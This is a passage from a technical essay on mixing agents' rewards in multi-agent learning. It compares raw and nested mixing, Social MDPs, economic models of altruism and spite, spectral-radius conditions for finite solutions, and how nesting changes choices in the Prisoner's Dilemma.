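Nested mixing still double counts rewards. Suppose A can give an apple to either B or C, and the apple is worth 1 to whoever eats it. A puts a weight of 0.5 on each of them, B puts a weight of 0.5 on C, and C puts no weight on anyone else. Under raw mixing, A is indifferent between giving the apple to B and giving it to C. Under nested mixing, giving it to B is worth 0.5 to A, but giving it to C is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, because C's reward counts once directly and again through B. If A also put a weight of 0.5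 on three more agents who each put a weight of 0.5 on C, giving C the apple would be worth 1.5 to A, so A would rather give it to C than eat it.

Whether this is a mistake depends on what the numbers represent. If u_B measures B's well-being, and B is better off when C eats, then C's apple benefits two agents and mixing raw rewards undercounts the benefit. But C doesn't need food more because other agents care about it, and feeding the agents others care about most first is a poor way to divide food. The argument from well-being is weaker for artificial agents, because a social term in a training reward is no evidence that anything is going well for the agent. A designer who wants A to support B's work has good reason to weight u_B, but raw rewards are probably better if the goal is for A to divide goods fairly.

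A related problem arises when adding up the shaped rewards of a whole group, and it affects raw mixing too. *Benefit-cost in a Benevolent Society* asks whether the benefits of a public project are the sum of people's private valuations, their altruistic valuations, or something else. Suppose a park is worth 10 to one resident, who would have to pay 12 for it, and a neighbour puts a weight of 0.5 on her welfare. The park leaves the resident at −2 and the neighbour at −1, because the neighbour should share her loss from the bill as well as her pleasure in the park. Both are worse off, but if the neighbour counts half of the resident's benefit and none of her cost, the total benefit is 15 and the park looks worth the 12 it costs.

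### Social MDPs

In *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2022), each agent infers the others' shaped rewards from their behaviour, because the environment doesn't provide those rewards. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the single-agent version of a Markov game. In a Social MDP, each agent has a physical goal, such as moving an object to a certain place, and a social goal of helping or hindering another agent.

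The reward depends on a level, l, which sets how many layers of other agents' motives the agent considers. In the notation used so far, it is

R_i^l = r_i + Σ_j w_ij R̃_j^(l−1) − c_i,

where r_i is the reward for i's physical goal, c_i is the cost of its action, and R̃_j^(l−1) is i's estimate of agent j's reward one level down. The general definition allows any function of that estimate, but the experiments simply multiply it by a weight.

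At level 0 the sum disappears, and the agent pursues only its physical goal. A level-1 agent assumes that the others are at level 0, so the rewards it estimates for them contain only physical goals and action costs. Level 1 is therefore raw mixing with estimated rewards. Nesting begins at level 2, where an agent assumes that the others are at level 1 and may have social goals of their own, so its estimate of their rewards can include care or spite.

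The agents see each other and the whole environment, but not each other's goals. Each agent starts by treating all of another agent's possible goals as equally likely. After every step, it raises the probability of the goals that best explain the other agent's last action. To calculate how likely an action was under a given goal, it solves the other agent's decision problem one level down and assumes that the other agent usually picks the better actions. Suppose a robot thinks its partner is equally likely to be helpful or hostile, and the partner then makes a move that a helpful robot would make with probability 0.6 and a hostile one with probability 0.1. The probability that the partner is helpful rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 86%.

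### The watering cans

The experiments in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* take place on a 10 by 10 grid with a yellow robot, a red robot, a watering can of each colour, a tree and a flower. The yellow robot can move the yellow watering can easily but incurs a large penalty for moving the red one. Its goal is to water the tree.

In one scenario the red robot has a weight of 2 on the yellow robot's reward and starts moving a can towards the tree. At level 1 the yellow robot cannot recognise this as help, and follows the red robot around. At level 2 it works out that the red robot is helping, predicts its path and goes straight to where it can take over the can. In another scenario the red robot has a weight of −1 and keeps the yellow robot from moving the yellow can. At level 1 the yellow robot keeps trying to move it. At level 2 it gives up and uses the red can, which is harder to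 move but not blocked.

These examples show the value of understanding another agent's motives more than of sharing them. In the helping scenario, the yellow robot's own social weight is 0, so its reward is the same at every level and only its predictions improve. In the hindering scenario, its weight is 0.5, so nesting changes its reward too, but better prediction is enough to explain why it switches cans.

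Twelve people watched ten videos, five scenarios at each of the two levels, and judged how strongly the robots were pursuing their social and physical goals. The table shows the correlation between their judgments and those of three models. Inverse planning also works backwards from actions to goals, while the cue-based model learns from features of the movements.

| Model | Social goal | Physical goal |
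|---|---|---|
| Social MDP | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Inverse planning | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Cue-based | 0.23 | 0.08 |

Social MDPs had only a small lead over inverse planning, and the study was small, although the lead was larger in the level-2 videos. Social MDPs also controlled the robots in the videos, so the model had an advantage in interpreting them.

The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of agents, because each agent must model all the others, and each of those models contains further models. With five agents, one agent at level 3 needs 4 models of level-2 agents, 16 of level-1 agents and 64 of level-0 agents, all multiplied by the number of goals it considers possible. The experiments use at most two agents. Possible ways to reduce the computation include ignoring distant agents and training a neural network to supply a first guess at the goals.

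A companion paper, *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), extends the method to cooperation, conflict, competition, coercion and exchange, five kinds of interaction taken from microsociology, the study of face-to-face encounters. The sign of the weight depends on the other agent's attitude. A competitive agent, for example, adds the reward of a partner that wants to cooperate and subtracts that of a partner that wants conflict. Twelve people watched 72 videos of level-2 agents and picked the intended interaction 82% of the time, compared with 73% for the model and 46% for inverse planning. Competition was the hardest to recognise for both people (62%) and the model (47%).

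### Older work on interdependent utilities

Tejwani and colleagues note that level 1 is mathematically equivalent to the economist David Levine's 1998 model of altruism and spite. They add that level 2 seems to have no counterpart in economics, where they say a player can help another player but can't help a player whose goal is to help a third.

That is too strong. The general altruism of Simon and colleagues is exactly a utility that contains other people's altruistic utilities, and they trace it to earlier work. Theodore Bergstrom analysed such utilities between generations in 1999, and David Pearce discussed in 2008 when they are coherent. In Gary Becker's still older model of the family, as Friedman explains in *The Economics of Altruism*, the altruist's utility function also contains the beneficiaries' utilities. (If the beneficiaries are selfish, though, nested and raw mixing come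 to the same thing.)

The economists' models have no fixed number of levels. Each person's utility can refer to the others' without limit, and a solution is a set of values that satisfies all the equations together. Social MDPs don't require finding such values because they stop after a few levels, and they add a way to infer the utilities from behaviour.

### What cutting off the recursion does

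Stopping early affects whose reward counts for more. The following calculations do not come from Tejwani and colleagues. They apply the reward equation above to two agents, without action costs, and assume each agent has correctly estimated the other's goals.

Let both agents have a weight of 2 on each other. At level 1, agent 1's reward is r_1 + 2r_2. At level 2 it adds twice agent 2's level-1 reward:

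r_1 + 2(r_2 + 2r_1) = 5r_1 + 2r_2.

The partner's reward counts twice as much as the agent's own at level 1, but only 0.4 times as much at level 2. The table continues the calculation and, for comparison, includes a pair whose weights are 0.5.

| Level | Agent 1's reward, both weights 2 | Ratio of other to self, both weights 2 | Ratio of other to self, both weights 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r_1 + 2r_2 | 2 | 0.5 |
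| 2 | 5r_1 + 2r_2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 5r_1 + 10r_2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 21r_1 + 10r_2 | 0.476 | 0.476 |
| 5 | 21r_1 + 42r_2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 85r_1 + 42r_2 | 0.494 | 0.494 |

With weights of 2, the agent values its partner's reward more than its own at odd levels and less at even levels. Each additional level adds one term, which applies to the partner's reward at odd levels and to the agent's own at even levels. When the weights are above 1, the newest term is always the largest, so it determines which reward counts more. With weights of 0.5, each new term is smaller than the last, and the ratio between the total weights on the two rewards converges.

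At even levels the two columns of ratios are identical. At level 2 the ratio is w/(1 + w²), which is the same for w and 1/w and never exceeds one half. *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs* describes a weight of 2 as putting much more weight on the social goal than the physical one, and a weight of 0.5 as doing the opposite. Yet two level-2 agents with mutual weights of 2 have the same preferences as two with mutual weights of 0.5. At level 1, an agent with a weight of 2 would give up 1 unit of its own reward to bring its partner 2 units, but at level 2 it would refuse.

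When one agent puts a positive weight on another that puts a negative weight on it, level-2 rewards can penalize an agent for achieving its own goal. At level 2, agent 1's own raw reward has a weight of 1 + w_12 w_21. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 2 on agent 2, which has a weight of −1 on agent 1. Agent 1's reward is then −r_1 + 2r_2, so it is rewarded for failing at its own goal, because its failure raises agent 2's reward. The paper's scenarios combine seven possible weights for each robot, from −2 to 2. In 6 of the 49 combinations, a level-2 robot would put a negative weight on its own goal, and in another 6 a weight of zero.

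The five-way extension has the same difficulty. A cooperative agent adds its partner's estimated reward to its own, so two cooperators weight each other equally at level 1, but at level 2 each has the reward 2r_i + r_j. Coercion adds a second copy of the agent's own goal, which gives 3r_i + r_j when the partner is cooperative. In this case, an agent that cooperates gives its partner's reward a weight of one half relative to its own, and an agent that coerces gives it one third.

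Raising the level doesn't help when the weights are large, because the alternation never stops. Removing the limit doesn't help either. Simon and colleagues use mutual weights of 2 as their example of utilities with no sensible solution. With small weights the cut-off does little harm, and a designer can choose the level according to how much computing the task allows.

### Recursive models that weight raw rewards

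Several models are recursive in name without being nested in this sense. Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, study how children might learn whose interests count, using what they call a recursive utility calculus. A person with a level-0 moral theory cares only about their own welfare. With the symbols changed to match the earlier formulas, the level-1 theory is

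U_i¹ = (1 − α_i) r_i + α_i Σ_j a_ij r_j,

where a_ij is between 0 and 1. This is raw mixing with an additive weight of α_i a_ij/(1 − α_i), and the main simulations, with a population of 20 agents, go no further.

The source of the weights is new. People assign a weight to each kind of relationship, such as kin, members of their own group and everyone, and a_ij is the sum of the weights for the relationships that apply. A learner who has seen how someone treats a sister can then predict how that person will treat a cousin. Learners also move their own moral weights towards those of people they value. If A values B and B cares about C, A may come to care about C too. This is a lasting change in A's own weights, whereas under nested mixing A's concern for C would end as soon as B's did.

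Appendix B of the 2017 paper does introduce nesting:

U_i^k = (1 − α_i^k) U_i^(k−1) + α_i^k Σ_j a_ij U_j^(k−1).

Unlike in Social MDPs, the agent's own term also comes from the level below, which changes the result considerably. For two agents with a_ij = 1 and α equal to one third at every level, the weight on the other relative to oneself is 0.5 at level 1, then 0.8, 0.93 and 0.98. Each level mixes the utilities again, so the agents move towards complete impartiality. If α is two thirds instead, the ratios are 2, 0.8, 1.08 and 0.98. Each agent still alternates between favouring the other and favouring itself, but the difference soon becomes negligible. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest letting α shrink from level to level so that the higher levels matter less. If it starts at one third and halves each time, the ratio settles at about 0.73.

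The appendix also lets a person's basic utility include a penalty for breaking moral rules. Anyone who cares about that person's utility then also has a reason to respect those rules. For example, a helper might avoid lying for a friend who objects to lies, even if the lie would make the friend richer. Weighting only the friend's welfare would leave out the friend's objection to lying.

In the reciprocal agent, the recursion is in the weight. Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis, gives it what he calls a recursive reciprocal utility:

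u_i = r_i + Σ_j B_ij r_j,

where B_ij is the probability, in i's estimation, that j has the same utility function as i. The published version, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, keeps this formula and names the agent the Bayesian Reciprocator. The definition is circular, since the utility function refers to itself, but the quantity that gets the weight is still j's raw reward. Because B_ij is a probability, the weight cannot exceed 1, and the agents' rewards cannot drive each other up without limit.

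In one of the games, a donor can pay 1 to give another player 3. A reciprocator gives if 3B > 1, where B is its probability that the other player is also a reciprocator, so B must be above one third. B starts at one half, with the remaining probability divided between a selfish type and an unconditionally altruistic one, so the reciprocator starts by giving. If the other player gives too, B rises to about two thirds, because giving makes only the selfish type unlikely. If the other player keeps its money for no apparent reason, B falls below 5% (assuming that players rarely act by mistake), and the reciprocator stops giving.

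Keeping the money may also be a justified response to a partner that kept first. To tell whether it is, the reciprocator must consider what the other player believes about its partner, which could lead to an endless series of beliefs about beliefs. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by tracking what each group of players has observed together and assuming that all its members draw the same conclusions. These nested beliefs affect only the weight the reciprocator puts on the other player's reward.

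In simulated evolution with populations of ten, reciprocators became the most common type once each pair played at least three rounds. They also did well when players never met twice, if others could observe enough of their actions. Observation errors were more damaging, because players who had seen different things wrongly assumed they agreed. Selfish players took over when the observation error rate was 7.5% or more.

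A reciprocator values, and therefore helps, only players that share its own utility function. Once it identifies an unconditional altruist, it gives that player a weight close to zero, just as it would a selfish player. A nested agent with a fixed positive weight would instead take on part of the altruist's concern for everyone else.

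## When mutual care has one finite solution

Social MDPs keep rewards finite by stopping after a few levels. Without a cut-off, every agent's shaped reward depends on the others' complete shaped rewards, so all the equations in u = r + Wu must hold at once. The weights alone determine whether these equations have exactly one finite solution, so a designer can check this before training. That check is not enough, because some weights give a single finite solution in which each agent's shaped reward rises whenever any agent, itself included, loses raw reward.

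### Two agents

Suppose two agents care about each other:

u_1 = r_1 + w_12 u_2

u_2 = r_2 + w_21 u_1

Replacing u_2 in the first equation with the right-hand side of the second gives

u_1 = r_1 + w_12 r_2 + w_12 w_21 u_1.

Now u_1 is the only unknown. Collecting its terms on the left and dividing gives

u_1 = (r_1 + w_12 r_2) / (1 − w_12 w_21).

The numerator is what agent 1 would train on under raw mixing, and the denominator comes from the loop between the two agents. If both weights are 0.5, the denominator is 0.75, so when agent 1 picks an apple worth 1, u_1 is 1.33 and u_2 is 0.67. Agent 1 gets more than 1 because agent 2 gains from the apple, agent 1 gains from agent 2's gain, and so on. Each trip round the loop multiplies the effect by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 + … adds up to 1.33.

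If the product of the two weights is less than 1, the denominator is positive and only rescales the reward, so agent 1 has the same preferences as under raw mixing. If the product is exactly 1, the formula divides by zero. If it is greater than 1, the denominator is negative, so positive weights in the numerator become negative.

### Any number of agents

The same steps work for a whole group in matrix notation. Let I be the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by I changes nothing, just as multiplying a number by 1 changes nothing. Subtracting Wu from both sides of u = r + Wu gives

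(I − W)u = r.

With ordinary numbers the next step would be to divide by 1 − w. The matrix version is to multiply by the inverse of I − W, the matrix that undoes multiplication by I − W:

u = (I − W)⁻¹ r.

The entry in row i and column j of this inverse is how much one unit of agent j's raw reward adds to agent i's shaped reward.

Another route to the solution shows where these entries come from. Replace the u on the right-hand side of u = r + Wu with r + Wu, and keep doing so:

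u = r + Wu = r + Wr + W²u = r + Wr + W²r + W³u = …

The term Wr contains the effects of direct care, W²r contains the effects that pass through one other agent, and W³r contains those that pass through two. In the chain where A cares about B and B cares about C, each with weight 0.5, the only non-zero entry in W² is A's weight of 0.25 on C. W³ is all zeros because no chain has three links, so the series ends at W²r. A group without loops always has a finite solution, however large its weights.

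When agents' care for one another forms loops, the series I + W + W² + … never runs out of terms, and its sum is finite only if the terms shrink fast enough. For an ordinary number w, the sum 1 + w + w² + … equals 1/(1 − w) when w lies between −1 and 1. At w = 2 the sum grows without limit, but 1/(1 − 2) is still −1. Similarly, the matrix (I − W)⁻¹ can exist and have ordinary-looking entries even when the matrix series has no finite sum.

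For matrices, the spectral radius takes the place of the size of w. Multiplying certain patterns of reward across the group by W scales them by a fixed factor without changing their proportions. These patterns are eigenvectors, and the factors are eigenvalues. *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2026) defines the spectral radius as the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues. Multiplying by W ten times scales a pattern by the tenth power of its factor, which is about 0.11 for a factor of 0.8 and about 6.2 for a factor of 1.2. The series converges for every set of raw rewards exactly when the spectral radius is below 1.

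If no weight is negative and every agent cares about every other agent, directly or through others, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that the most amplified pattern has the same sign for every agent. As the weights increase, gains or losses shared by the whole group are therefore the first to grow without bound.

For two agents, the spectral radius is the square root of the absolute value of the product of their weights. Weights of 3 and 0.2 give √0.6, or about 0.77, which is below 1, so the solution is finite. An agent can therefore put a weight well above 1 on another if the other's weight on it is small enough.

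### A check on each row

If the absolute values of the weights in each row of W add up to less than 1, the spectral radius is also below 1. This can be checked by eye, without computing eigenvalues.

We can see why by calculating the shaped rewards in rounds. Each agent starts with its raw reward. In each round, its shaped reward becomes that raw reward plus the weighted shaped rewards the others had in the previous round. If no agent's shaped reward changes by more than 1 in one round, each can change by at most its row total in the next. With a largest row total of 0.8, the changes are then at most 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512 in successive rounds, and the rewards converge. Economists say that I − W has a dominant diagonal, because the 1 on the diagonal is larger than the other weights in its row combined.

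This check can raise false alarms. Weights of 3 and 0.2 fail it, although their spectral radius is only 0.77. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices in a form that avoids the problem. Shinotsuka (2001), in *Interdependent Utility Functions in an Intergenerational Context*, states this version: for each agent there must be a positive number d_i such that

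Σ_j w_ij d_j < d_i.

For the weights 3 and 0.2, the numbers d_1 = 4 and d_2 = 1 work, since 3 × 1 is less than 4 and 0.2 × 4 is less than 1. This is equivalent to measuring agent 1's shaped reward in units four times as large, which turns the weights into 0.75 and 0.8. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (2023) also explains the condition as a rescaling of utilities that brings the total effect of others' utilities on each person's own below 1. When no weight is negative, some choice of numbers passes the rescaled check exactly when the spectral radius is below 1.

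An equivalent test for non-negative weights, the Hawkins–Simon condition, comes from the study of industries that use one another's products. If steelmaking uses coal and coal mining uses steel, some steel is left for customers only if making a tonne of steel uses less than a tonne, including the steel used to mine the coal. For two agents, the condition is w_12 w_21 < 1. In 1983 David Pearce used a condition of this kind to limit how strongly sympathetic people can respond to one another's utilities.

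### No solution, two solutions and a solution with the wrong sign

Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, collect three small examples of what can happen when such limits fail.

In an example from Pearce, two people each have the utility u_i = 1 + u_j. Substituting one equation into the other gives u_1 = 2 + u_1, which no number satisfies. This is nested mixing with raw rewards of 1 and weights of 1. Calculated in rounds, both utilities rise by 1 each time and never stop. (If the raw rewards were 1 and −1 instead, the two equations would be the same equation, and there would be infinitely many solutions.)

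In an example from Vásquez and Weretka, u_i = √u_j, so both people's utilities can be 0 or both can be 1. Ray and Vohra interpret this as two people who love each other and could both be happy or both be unhappy. Fixed weights can't produce exactly two solutions, because linear equations always have none, one or infinitely many. Here the strength of care varies, since a small improvement in the other person's utility has a huge effect near 0 and a modest one near 1. If both utilities start at 0.01, they rise over successive rounds to 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75 and on towards 1, but if both start at exactly 0, they stay there.

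In the third example, which draws on Pearce and Bergstrom, u_i = x_i + 2u_j, where x_i is what person i gets directly. The product of the weights is 4, so the denominator is 1 − 4 = −3, and the only solution is

u_i = −(x_i + 2x_j)/3.

The two people enjoy what they get and sympathise with each other, yet each has a higher utility when either gets less. An agent trained on this reward would try to destroy both its own apples and its partner's, with its partner's losses counting twice as much as its own. The ratio of the two weights is still 2, as in raw mixing, so a designer who looked only at the ratio would miss the change of sign.

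Pearce calls the solution unstable because no plausible process leads to it. If x_1 falls by 1, person 1's utility should first fall by 1, which lowers person 2's by 2, which lowers person 1's by another 4. The losses keep growing, but in the formula, person 1's utility rises by 1/3.

*Games with Synergistic Preferences* (Jamison, 2011) makes the same point with an example of good fortune. If two people each get 1 and add twice the other's utility from the previous round, their utilities in successive rounds are 1, 3, 7 and 15. Solving the equations directly gives −1 for both, since 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1, but any departure from that solution doubles every round. Jamison therefore defines utility as the limit of the rounds and accepts a solution of the equations only when the rounds converge to it. He proves that they always do for two players with fixed weights between −1 and 1. The proof uses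 only the product of the weights, so it also covers weights of 3 and 0.2, whose product is 0.6.

Strong spite can reverse the signs too. Ray and Vohra credit Bergstrom with a story about Hatfield and McCoy, two men who hate each other and enjoy their own whiskey, of which each can drink at most one unit. With u_i = x_i − 2u_j, the solution is

u_i = −x_i/3 + 2x_j/3.

Each man does best by drinking none of his own whiskey, so both have a utility of 0. If both drank a full unit, each would have a utility of one third.

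With negative weights, the shaped rewards can diverge even when the signs in the solution look sensible. Suppose agent 1 has a weight of 2 on agent 2, which has a weight of −1 on agent 1. The denominator is 1 + 2 = 3, and u_1 = (r_1 + 2r_2)/3 looks sensible, but the spectral radius is √2, or about 1.41. If agent 1 picks an apple worth 1, its shaped reward runs through 1, 1, −1, −1, 3, 3, −5, −5 and so on in successive rounds, and never approaches one third. Weights of opposite sign cause no such problem when they are small enough. *Affective interdependence and welfare* gives an example of one sympathetic and one spiteful person in which the spectral radius stays below one half.

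Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it avoids all three failures. A coherent system has exactly one solution for every combination of actions, and large enough utilities always shrink when put back into the formulas. (They measure size by the largest utility in the group, so the weights 3 and 0.2 qualify only after rescaling.) Neither requirement implies the other. The square-root example meets the second but has two solutions, while u_i = x_i + 2u_j has one solution but fails the second because large utilities grow. Their theorem that every equilibrium is efficient needs both requirements to hold for the whole group and for every subgroup.

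Capping the rewards keeps them finite but can allow several solutions. Shinotsuka proves that at least one solution exists if each person's utility stays within fixed limits and never falls when another's rises. Suppose a designer gives two agents weights of 2 and limits their shaped rewards to between −10 and 10. If both have a raw reward of 1, three solutions satisfy the equations, with both shaped rewards at 10, −1, or −10. If the designer calculates the rewards in repeated rounds, starting both agents at the same value, the result depends on that value. Starting values above −1 lead to 10, and those below it lead to −10.

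### How group size matters

Weights that work well in a small group can fail when one more agent joins. Suppose every agent puts a weight of 0.3 on every other. If all n agents have a raw reward of 1, symmetry gives them all the same shaped reward u, and

u = 1 + 0.3(n − 1)u, so u = 1/(1 − 0.3(n − 1)).

This is also the total weight each agent puts on the group's raw rewards. The spectral radius is 0.3(n − 1), and each round multiplies any fortune that all the agents share by this factor.

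| Agents | Spectral radius | Weight on own raw reward | Weight on each other agent's | Total weight | Total after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.35 | 0.58 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 3.08 | 2.31 | 10 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.2 | −0.38 | −1.15 | −5 | 32.2 |

Adding a fourth agent raises the total weight from 2.5 to 10. Adding a fifth makes every weight negative, so when all five agents earn 1, each has a shaped reward of −5. Under raw mixing, with a weight of 0.3 on each other agent's reward, each would have 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. Any four of the five agents would have a stable solution by themselves, so no particular agent causes the failure.

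The last column shows that calculating in rounds also gives a wrong answer for five agents, but the total grows without limit instead of turning negative. Learning agents that use one another's latest shaped rewards would be calculating in rounds, while a program that inverts I − W will return the negative weights without warning. If W has no negative entries but the inverse of I − W does, the spectral radius of W must be above 1.

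The four-agent group is stable, but raising every weight from 0.3 to 0.32 raises the total from 10 to 25. The total also settles slowly. With weights of 0.3, it is still almost a third short after ten rounds. As the spectral radius approaches 1, long chains of care dominate the result, and an agent's own reward counts hardly more than anyone else's. At a weight of 0.3, another agent's reward counts 0.43 times as much as one's own in a group of three and 0.75 times as much in a group of four.

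With equal weights, stability requires each weight to be below 1/(n − 1), which is 0.25 for five agents and 0.11 for ten. The weights can be larger in a large group if each agent cares about only a few others. For example, if each agent in a ring puts a weight of 0.3 on each of its two neighbours, every row total is 0.6. Each agent's total weight on raw rewards is then 2.5, for any ring of three or more agents.

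Economists have studied an endless version of this arrangement, in which each generation of a family cares about its parents and its children. Kimball in 1987, and Hori and Kanaya in 1989, published theories of this two-sided altruism. Bergstrom extended them and showed that the theory of dominant diagonals also holds for infinitely many generations. In Shinotsuka's simpler version of the condition, the row totals must stay below 1 by some fixed margin. With weights of 0.3 in both directions, a generation far from the start of the line gives its children's raw reward one third of the weight it gives its own, its grandchildren's one ninth, and so on.

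The discounted return in reinforcement learning has a one-way version of this structure, in which each step's return includes the next step's return, weighted by γ.

### Shares that sum to 1

A designer can avoid the group-size problem by using shares instead of additive weights. Let agent i train on

u_i = (1 − α_i) r_i + α_i × (a weighted average of the other agents' shaped rewards),

with every α_i at least 0 and below 1. The weights that agent i puts on others' shaped rewards add up to α_i, so every row passes the dominant-diagonal check, whatever the size of the group.

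The shaped rewards also stay within the range of the raw rewards. Suppose agent i has the highest shaped reward, M. The average in its formula can't exceed M, because no agent has a higher shaped reward, so M ≤ (1 − α_i) r_i + α_i M. Subtracting α_i M from both sides and dividing by 1 − α_i gives M ≤ r_i, so M is no higher than the highest raw reward in the group. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the lowest shaped reward is no lower than the lowest raw reward. For example, if three agents with α = 0.5 each divide their care equally between the other two and earn 0, 4 and 10, their shaped rewards are 2.8, 4.4 and 6.8.

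Here, the raw-mixing rule for converting shares to additive weights can make the weights on both agents' raw rewards negative. Suppose two agents each train on 0.4 of their own raw reward plus 0.6 of the other's shaped reward. Solving for the shaped rewards gives each agent a weight of 0.625 on its own raw reward and 0.375 on its partner's. The raw-mixing rule would set the additive weight on the partner's shaped reward to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, which changes those weights to −0.8 and −1.2. The correct additive weight is 0.6.

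Simon and colleagues derive the general solution for two people. With α standing for the share given to the other, it is

u_1 = [(1 − α_1) r_1 + α_1(1 − α_2) r_2] / (1 − α_1 α_2).

Simon and colleagues show that two altruists who keep responding to each other still end up with different preferences. The difference between their utilities is (1 − α_1)(1 − α_2)/(1 − α_1 α_2) times the difference between their raw rewards. With both shares at 0.5, a third of the original difference remains.

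The difference disappears if one agent is wholly selfless. Suppose α_1 is 1 and α_2 is 0.5. Then u_1 and u_2 both equal r_2. Agent 2 gives half its weight to agent 1, but agent 1 trains only on agent 2's shaped reward, so agent 1's raw reward drops out.

If both agents are selfless, the formula becomes 0/0. Both equations reduce to u_1 = u_2, which holds for any equal pair of shaped rewards, such as 0 and 0 or 7 and 7. Each agent's shaped reward is the other's, with no contribution from the environment. Calculating in rounds doesn't help, because agents that start at 3 and 5 swap values forever.

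Three selfless agents, each counting only the values of the other two, would settle on a shared value. Golub describes the same arithmetic in Morris DeGroot's model of opinions, in which people repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of other people's. If three agents start at 0, 3 and 6 and each repeatedly takes the average of the other two, all three approach 3. This value isn't useful, because it depends only on the starting values and nothing the agents do in the environment can change it.

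A group that includes selfless agents can still have a unique solution. It does if following the links from each agent to those it cares about eventually leads to an agent that keeps some weight on its own raw reward. But if two selfless agents care only about each other, their mixed rewards are undetermined, and so are those of every agent that cares about them.

A formula can also leave out the raw reward by accident. Jamison considers a player whose utility is the average of her own utility and her opponent's, instead of the average of her own payoff and her opponent's utility. The equation u_1 = 0.5u_1 + 0.5u_2 simplifies to u_1 = u_2, so her utility equals her opponent's whatever her own payoff is.

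### When the weights come from people

Simon and colleagues want to help people make decisions together, so they also consider utilities that are not weighted sums. For two people, they measure how much a small change in each one's utility affects the other's. If the product of these two effects isn't 1 at a known solution, then by the implicit function theorem, both utilities can be written in terms of raw rewards near that solution.

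That condition is weak. The equations u_i = x_i + 2u_j meet it, since the product is 4. The square-root utilities also meet it at the solution where both equal 1, since the product there is one quarter, but the theorem doesn't cover their other solution, at 0. Simon and colleagues recognise that coherence requires more. For two people, they suggest also requiring that the product not exceed 1, and for larger groups they refer to the Hawkins–Simon condition.

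They consider these extra checks generally unnecessary in practice, because decision analysts usually scale people's weights to sum to 1. This is reasonable for a couple choosing a restaurant, but a designer of learning agents may put the weights straight into the program without scaling them. The Social MDP experiments used weights of 2.

Simon and colleagues also simplify large groups by treating the group itself as an extra member. Each person cares about the group's success but not directly about other individuals, while the group's success depends partly on how well each person is doing. Their example is a team of volunteers choosing its next activity, where the team succeeds only if its members stay motivated. For ten people, this takes 20 weights instead of the 90 needed for everyone to care about one another directly.

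For positive weights, this arrangement is stable if multiplying each member's weight on the group by the group's weight on that member, then adding up the results, gives less than 1. With ten members who each put a weight of 0.5 on the group, the group's weight on each member must be below 0.2. If that weight is 0.15, the sum is 0.75, and a member's shaped reward is 1.3 times its own raw reward, plus 0.3 times each other member's raw reward, plus twice the group's own performance.

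The drawback is that everyone must rank changes in other members' outcomes the same way the group does. A volunteer who would rather see a friend do well than a stranger fits the model only if the group shares that preference.

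## How nested care changes choices and outcomes

When the weights are small enough for nested rewards to have one finite solution, nesting with two agents and additive weights only rescales each agent's reward, so it doesn't change what the agents do. With shares that sum to 1, or with three or more agents, nesting can reverse an agent's choice.

### Two agents with additive weights

The solution for two agents was

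u_1 = (r_1 + w_12 r_2) / (1 − w_12 w_21).

The denominator is a positive constant that only rescales the reward agent 1 would get under raw mixing. Agent 2's weight on agent 1 appears only in the denominator, so it affects the size of agent 1's training reward but not what agent 1 prefers.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, where both agents have a weight of 0.7, raw mixing gives an agent facing a cooperator 5.1 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. Nested mixing divides both values by 0.51, which gives 10 and about 9.8, so their ranking stays the same. Cooperation becomes dominant at a weight of two thirds under either design. Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet (2016), in *Altruism in Networks*, note that economists have long known of this equivalence and show that it breaks down in larger networks.

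### Two agents with shares

The equivalence also fails for two agents if the designer uses shares. When both agents have the same share, α, the general solution from the previous section simplifies to

u_1 = [1/(1 + α)] r_1 + [α/(1 + α)] r_2.

Each agent therefore gives its partner's raw reward a share of α/(1 + α). At α = 0.5 this share is one third, compared with one half under raw mixing. It stays below one half for any α below 1, so each agent always weights its own raw reward more than its partner's. Under raw mixing, an agent with α = 0.9 weights its partner's reward nine times as much as its own.

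The table shows the training rewards in the Prisoner's Dilemma when both agents have α = 0.5.

| | Raw, partner cooperates | Raw, partner defects | Nested, partner cooperates | Nested, partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 1.67 |
| **Defect** | 2.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 1 |

Under raw mixing, an agent does better by cooperating whatever its partner does, but under nested mixing it does better by defecting against a cooperator. Cooperation becomes dominant under nested mixing only when α/(1 + α) reaches 0.4, which requires an α of two thirds.

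Mutual defection doesn't become an equilibrium again, however, because a nested agent prefers to cooperate against a defector whenever α is above 0.25. Between 0.25 and two thirds, the game therefore has two equilibria, in each of which one agent cooperates and the other defects. Raw mixing produces the same two equilibria between 0.2 and 0.4.

Nesting weakens care here because the partner's shaped reward contains only part of the partner's own raw reward. The rest comes back to the first agent. When the shares differ, the general solution that Simon and colleagues derive implies that agent 1's effective weight on agent 2 is

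α_1(1 − α_2)/(1 − α_1).

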